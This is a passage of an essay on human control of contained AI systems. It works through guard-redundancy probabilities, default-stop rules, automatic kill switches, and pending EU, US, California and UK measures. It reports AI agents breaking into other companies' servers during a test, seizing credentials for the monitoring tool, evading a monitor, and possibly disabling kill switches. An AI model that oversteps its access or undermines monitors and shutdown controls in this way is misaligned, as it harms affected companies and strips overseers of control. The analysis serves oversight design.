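These cases don't show whether people refuse a machine about as often as they give in. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many people faced a similar decision, and most of them are unknown because their cases never became famous.

People remember dramatic refusals because they make good stories. Besides Petrov, Sweeney mentions a Soviet submarine in 1962 whose captain was ready to launch a nuclear torpedo. Three officers had to agree, and one refused. Sweeney also mentions a false alarm in 1979 that hardly anyone remembers. Because of computer errors, several US military headquarters received warnings that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. The military prepared its bombers for launch, and then reports from radar and satellites showed that there was no attack. There were three more false alarms in the following weeks. The safeguards worked in these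 false alarms without a famous act of disobedience.

Petrov thought his refusal was unusual. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed his colleagues, whom the army had taught to give and obey orders, would have reported an attack. If he was right, the case people most often cite to show that a human will overrule a machine is evidence that most people in his position would not have done so. Nobody tested his colleagues, so he may have been wrong about them.

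Bad decisions become known in a different way. The judgement of June 27 is known only because the agents later broke into another company, which led OpenAI to search its records. Staff at AI developers may have made many similar decisions to let a test continue, and most of those tests may have ended harmlessly. The June decision looks worse in hindsight than it would in a list of all such decisions. Similarly, one maintainer's refusal does not show how many reviewers have unknowingly approved malicious code. AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

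A company could begin to estimate how often its staff stop a system by recording every alert that required them to decide whether to stop one, including false alarms, and publishing the results. It could also run unannounced drills to find out what people do when they believe an order is real. Even a complete record would omit any operator who let an AI out and never found out.

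## Rules and laws that give people the power to stop a system

A developer can't choose how often its guards make mistakes, but it can choose how many of them must agree before anyone acts. All of them should have to agree before anyone connects the network cable, since the danger is that a guard will say yes too easily. One guard should be enough to shut the system down at the power switch, because others may hold back when they should act.

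### How many people should have to agree

Suppose two guards decide whether the contained AI gets a network connection, and each wrongly approves it with probability 0.1, independently of the other. If both must approve, the AI gets the connection with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If one approval is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, almost double the risk with a single guard.

Now suppose a real alarm goes off and each guard fails to press the stop button with probability 0.2. If either guard can stop the system alone, the system keeps running only when both fail, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If both must act, the stop fails with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.

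| | One guard | Two guards, either is enough | Two guards, both must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong release** | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| **Failed stop** | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Two guards make fewer errors of both kinds than a three-member committee that votes by majority, provided that both guards must agree to release the system and either one can stop it. If its members are as fallible as these guards, the committee wrongly releases the system with probability 0.028 and fails to stop it with probability 0.104.

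These rules make the less serious mistakes more common. If each of two guards would independently press stop in 5% of false alarms, a system that either can stop will halt needlessly in almost 10% of them, compared with 5% for a single guard. Two guards who must both approve a request will also turn down more safe requests than one would. A company can usually restart a system or reconsider a request, but it may never recover an AI that has escaped.

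The equipment has to enforce the rule. If company policy requires two signatures for a network connection but either technician can plug in the cable alone, the relevant probability is 0.19. A lock that needs two keys, or the shared-secret schemes that Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend, would bring it back towards 0.01. One person must be able to use the power switch without a second key.

### Errors that guards share

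Two guards at the same company have probably had the same training, and they may be reading the same misleading message from the AI. Suppose that a tenth of each guard's wrong approvals come from causes that mislead both at once. Both then err together with probability 0.01, and each errs separately with probability 0.09, so the probability of a wrong release is about

0.01 + 0.09² ≈ 0.018.

A third guard reduces this only to about 0.011, and adding more similar guards cannot bring it below 0.01. After the second guard, a developer would gain more by making the guards different from one another, for instance by choosing one who never reads the AI's messages and checks only what the connection would allow.

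The political scientist Scott Sagan examined security at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He argued that adding guards may make each one less careful, because they expect a colleague to catch what they miss, and that an organisation may take greater risks because it feels well protected. Each new guard is also another insider who could betray the site.

Carelessness alone would cancel the benefit of a second guard only if it were severe. If having a colleague raises each guard's chance of failing to press stop from 0.2 to 0.3, both fail with probability 0.09, less than half the failure rate of one careful guard. The pair does worse than one careful guard only if each fails more than about 45% of the time. Greater risk-taking is harder to offset, because a company that trusts its two guards might run a system it would otherwise have left off. Sagan explains how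 redundancy can backfire, but not how often it would among people guarding an AI.

### Stopping when nobody is sure

Even when one person can stop the system alone, she still has to decide to do it. A default-stop rule makes that decision easier because she doesn't have to prove that the danger is real. OpenAI, for example, now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, now page staff at any hour, and the people paged are allowed to end the experiments concerned.

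The rule makes sense if a missed escape would do much more harm than a needless pause. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is genuine, *H* the harm if staff ignore a genuine one, and *C* the cost of stopping for a false one. Stopping is the better choice on average when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If ignoring a genuine alert would do 100 times as much harm as stopping the system, staff should stop it whenever an alert has more than about a 1% chance of being genuine. But alerts from a monitor for rare events can fall below that threshold. In the earlier example of a million actions, only 0.8% of the flags were genuine, so stopping for every flag would have done more harm than it prevented. OpenAI avoids some of this problem by paging people at any hour only for its most severe alerts.

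The procedure still depends on people doing as OpenAI expects. If a responder answers the page but is still investigating after 45 minutes, the agents keep running. OpenAI is working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody answers within a short period. This would help if a responder slept through the page, but not if they answered and then hesitated. A timer that stopped the run unless somebody had cleared the alert would cover both cases.

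OpenAI also does not specify what happens if the three teams disagree. The researchers, who help judge whether the alert is false, may want the results of the run. Clearing an alert is like approving a release, so the voting rule for releases suggests that any one team could pause a run, but all three should have to agree before it continues.

Hardware could enforce a similar default. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. If that authorisation expired every night, the racks would stop if the technician chose not to renew it or fell asleep before doing so. The think tank acknowledges that engineers would have to secure today's versions of the technology against determined attempts to bypass it, and that countries would need to coordinate. According to The Indian Express (2026), changes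 to chip designs on this scale could take years.

### Automatic shutdown and human judgement

An automatic power cutoff removes the risk that an operator will be reluctant to act or that the contained AI will talk them out of it. It can also act within seconds, whereas OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours to start stopping runs on 19 July. But a person may know that a security test is scheduled for that evening, or that an odd burst of traffic comes from a new backup program.

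Suppose a company has 200 severe alerts a year, of which ten are genuine. An automatic switch stops the system all 200 times, so 190 stops are needless. A responder who recognises 90% of the false alarms and 80% of the genuine ones causes only 19 needless stops but lets two real incidents continue. The automatic switch therefore causes 171 more needless stops than the responder but prevents two missed incidents. It is worth having if one missed incident is worse than about 86 needless stops, which seems likely for an escape but unlikely for a minor breach of the rules.

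A company can often get most of both advantages by letting the machine pause the system immediately and having people decide whether to resume. If people took 30 minutes to clear each of the 190 false alarms, the company would lose 95 hours of work a year. This suits a training run, which can continue from its last saved state, much better than a service that a hospital is using. Two people should have to approve a restart, since it gives the system back whatever access it had.

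An automatic switch works only if something triggers it. Half the simulated attacks in Anthropic's test escaped the monitor every time, so a switch connected to that monitor would not have stopped them. The switch can also become a target. The Indian Express reports concerns that hackers could take over a software kill switch, and that a group of agents might learn to dismantle one by sharing what they discover. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the tool that had raised the alarm. The technician's circuit breaker is slower, but it would still work if agents took over the software switch.

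Responders also need time to find everything that is running. OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task, so that responders don't have to search for each copy. Companies that use AI agents but don't develop them can buy something similar. Axios describes "Agent Kill Switch", a Salesforce product that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or an entire company account. It also blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work. Salesforce claims the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is a vendor's description of its own product.

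### What a stop costs other people

A false alarm does more harm when more people depend on the system. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that suddenly losing a model could disrupt businesses overnight, and that a switch triggered too readily could itself cause economic harm. Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, expects smaller companies to suffer most because many of them rely on the same few models.

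Companies can avoid some of this harm. Guccione recommends that they list the processes that depend on each model and prepare a fallback for the important ones. By the formula for *p*, if a missed incident is ten times as bad as a needless stop, responders should stop the system only when the chance that an alert is genuine exceeds 9%. If good fallbacks reduce the harm from a stop to a tenth, that threshold falls to 1%, so a backup for the hospital also makes it easier for the technician to cut the power.

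Many organisations might be unable to stop an agent even if they wanted to. In a July 2026 report by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The survey covers businesses that use AI, not the laboratories that build the most dangerous systems, and Kiteworks, as a security company, has a commercial interest in finding a gap.

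### Who may order a stop

Governments have begun to write rules for stopping AI, but most are not yet in force. The table covers the main laws, bills and guidance as of December 2026.

| Measure and status | Who must be able to stop what | Who may order a stop | An operator who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 14:** law, with the duty postponed to December 2027 or later | People overseeing a "high-risk" system must be able to halt it | The organisation using the system; national authorities can also restrict or withdraw it | She may disregard the system's output; Article 14 does not cover her refusing to stop it |
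| **US AI Kill Switch Act:** House bill | Large AI companies must be able to shut down their most expensive models | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | Fines fall on the company, with no clause on individual staff |
| **US AI Emergency Button Act:** Senate bill | Developers must build a switch into advanced models | The bill leaves the decision to the developer | Kennedy's account of the bill mentions no remedy |
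| **California's order of 18 September and the resulting recommendations:** not binding on companies | Developers of large models would have to show that they can shut them down | State officials, in an emergency | The state could act when a company refuses; more staff could report dangers |
| **UK cybersecurity guidance of August 2026:** advice | Organisations that run AI agents | The organisation itself | Guidance creates no duty for her to refuse |

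### The European Union's stop button

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by how they are used. Its "high-risk" uses include recruitment, credit scoring and some police work, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse what a system produces, and to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The safe state matters because a surgical robot that simply lost power might injure the patient.

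The article also names automation bias and requires makers to help overseers stay aware of it. Awareness seems to be weak protection, since the physicians kept following wrong advice when it came with citations. Article 26 adds that whoever uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Green's objection to such requirements applies here, because a company could satisfy much of this on paper without showing that its overseers catch errors.

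For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 prohibits anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. A false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest. Lawmakers allowed exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate, though many of the most serious consequences of a false match arise in those areas.

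The Act's high-risk duties do not yet bind anyone. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, Article 14's stop-button requirement would rarely help the technician in the server room, because the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A contained AI that its developer is still studying would usually be exempt.

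### Bills in the US Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the American proposals. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing, and companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering such technology to others. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down altogether.

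The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct by a system that kills ten people or does $100 million in damage
- a system's concealing its abilities or actions from monitors
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal nobody intended.

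A company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and confirm that it had carried out the order. Inspectors would then check that it had. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force while the request was pending. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

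*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, describes orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, because the Secretary could use the emergency power only after an incident has occurred. But a loss-of-control scenario counts as an incident in itself, so the Secretary could sometimes act before anyone dies.

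The bill's exclusion of testing is a more awkward gap. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the sponsors cited the break-in as an example of the danger, yet the bill counts incidents only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. A court might decide that the test ended when they entered another company's servers, but the text does not settle this. The bill also ties a company's duties to technology it offers to others, so it might not cover the internal research model that did most of the damage. The draft is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed the incident, which may explain why its wording fits badly.

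The bill excludes testing, the stage at which a developer is most likely to be containing an AI. The exclusion has a reasonable purpose, since developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a duty to report every simulated escape would swamp officials and discourage testing. An exception for tests that have effects outside the test environment would avoid both problems and still cover a case like Hugging Face.

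A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The fine would be a powerful threat to a company that earns $500 million a year from its models, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earns $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, could find it cheaper to pay the fine than to obey an order that stopped all of its sales. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, though a dangerous system might keep running while the lawyers prepared their case.

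Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is less strict. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that it would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide whether to use it. The bill would help a company that wants to stop a model and can't, but it wouldn't make an unwilling company stop one. The on-call decision in June shows that a developer may judge a stop unnecessary even when no customers would notice.

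On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. His objection has some force against a broad mandate, since shutting down a prescription checker could do more harm than leaving it on. The House bill's cost and revenue thresholds partly address this, but a prescription checker may run on a model they cover. Officials applying the House bill would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether such services could move to a backup or an older model.

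Congressman Tom Kean introduced a separate AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September. ITPro also mentions the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency develop guidelines for controlling AI agents. None of these bills has become law. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported in September that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the November elections. Any bill not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

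### California's order and recommendations

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to turn off powerful models under their control, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He worried that it would stifle innovation and that it exempted smaller models that might be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026). OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face had publicly criticised the bill, in part for "technically infeasible requirements", as Jackson (2025) recounts in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*.

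On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed an executive order that revived the idea. The order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, but did not require any company to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. One option was a switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would continually verify, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Repeated checks would matter because a switch that worked on one model may not reach every copy of its successor.

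The recommendations came out in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would require verified procedures for shutting down models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would use this power when companies refused to contain a system themselves, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Of the proposals in the table, California's most clearly addresses a refusal to carry out a containment plan, though only a refusal by the company.

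California officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control before issuing an emergency order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer would have to obey at once but could ask a court to suspend the order.

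This is almost the reverse of OpenAI's default-stop rule. A government has good reason to be more cautious than a company, because it would be closing down somebody else's business. But many alarms will fall between the two standards, where the evidence is too strong to dismiss but not strong enough for the state to act. In those cases the decision stays with the company and whoever is on call.

The people who verify the switch may also have divided loyalties. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Under the recommendations, the state could assign auditors itself and revoke the licences of those who lack independence.

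All of this needs legislation, which lawmakers could propose from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue "real shutdown authority". Even a strong state law would have practical limits. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that anyone shutting down a widespread AI would first have to find all of it. If the system were contained in a known building, somebody would still have to carry out the state's order.

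### Guidance in the United Kingdom

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives advice and cannot order a company to shut down an AI. An organisation that follows its August 2026 guidance on disconnecting AI agents has to decide for itself who may disconnect them. The guidance helps a company that already wants to be able to stop its agents, but it gives no outsider the power to overrule a company that wants to keep them running.

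### Staff who stop a system, or refuse to

A technician with the authority to cut the power may still fear losing her job if the alarm is false. During the Piper Alpha fire, the manager of a neighbouring platform waited for somebody senior to take responsibility for stopping production. US safety rules for offshore oil work now require companies to let all personnel stop work or decline a task, without fear of reprisal, when they see an imminent danger. None of the AI measures described here gives staff an equivalent right.

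The closest legal protection for people who stop a system covers those who report dangers. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, forbids AI companies to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger if those employees are responsible for managing serious safety risks. The state keeps such reports out of the public record. The November recommendations would extend protection to former employees and to contractors, who often service the machines in data centres. But cutting the power is not a report, so these protections may not cover a technician who does it.

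A right to stop a system would need limits, because an employee with a grudge could use it to sabotage a competitor's launch or a colleague's work. A company could protect anyone who stops a system in good faith, even if the alarm was false, and require them to record their reasons for later review. It would also have to treat a mistaken stop more leniently than a mistaken release, because an employee who faces the same reprimand for both has little reason to prefer the safer mistake.

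The measures are even less specific about a technician who refuses an order to cut the power. The AI Kill Switch Act counts "interference with" a lawful shutdown instruction as an incident but doesn't specify who must interfere, so it might apply to an employee who hid the key to the switch room. It is much less likely to apply to one who simply did nothing. In either case, the bill would fine her employer, who could dismiss her, but dismissing her wouldn't cut the power.

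Punishing an operator more severely for refusing to shut down the system would probably not help much, since a person who believes that a shutdown will kill a patient or destroy a conscious being may accept the punishment. But the fines give her employer a reason to station a second person within reach of the switch. If each of them has a 20% chance of refusing, for unrelated reasons, both will refuse and the order will fail 4% of the time. A shared belief that the machine can suffer, or that the hospital has no backup, would raise that figure. The company can disprove the second belief by testing the backup before any shutdown order comes.
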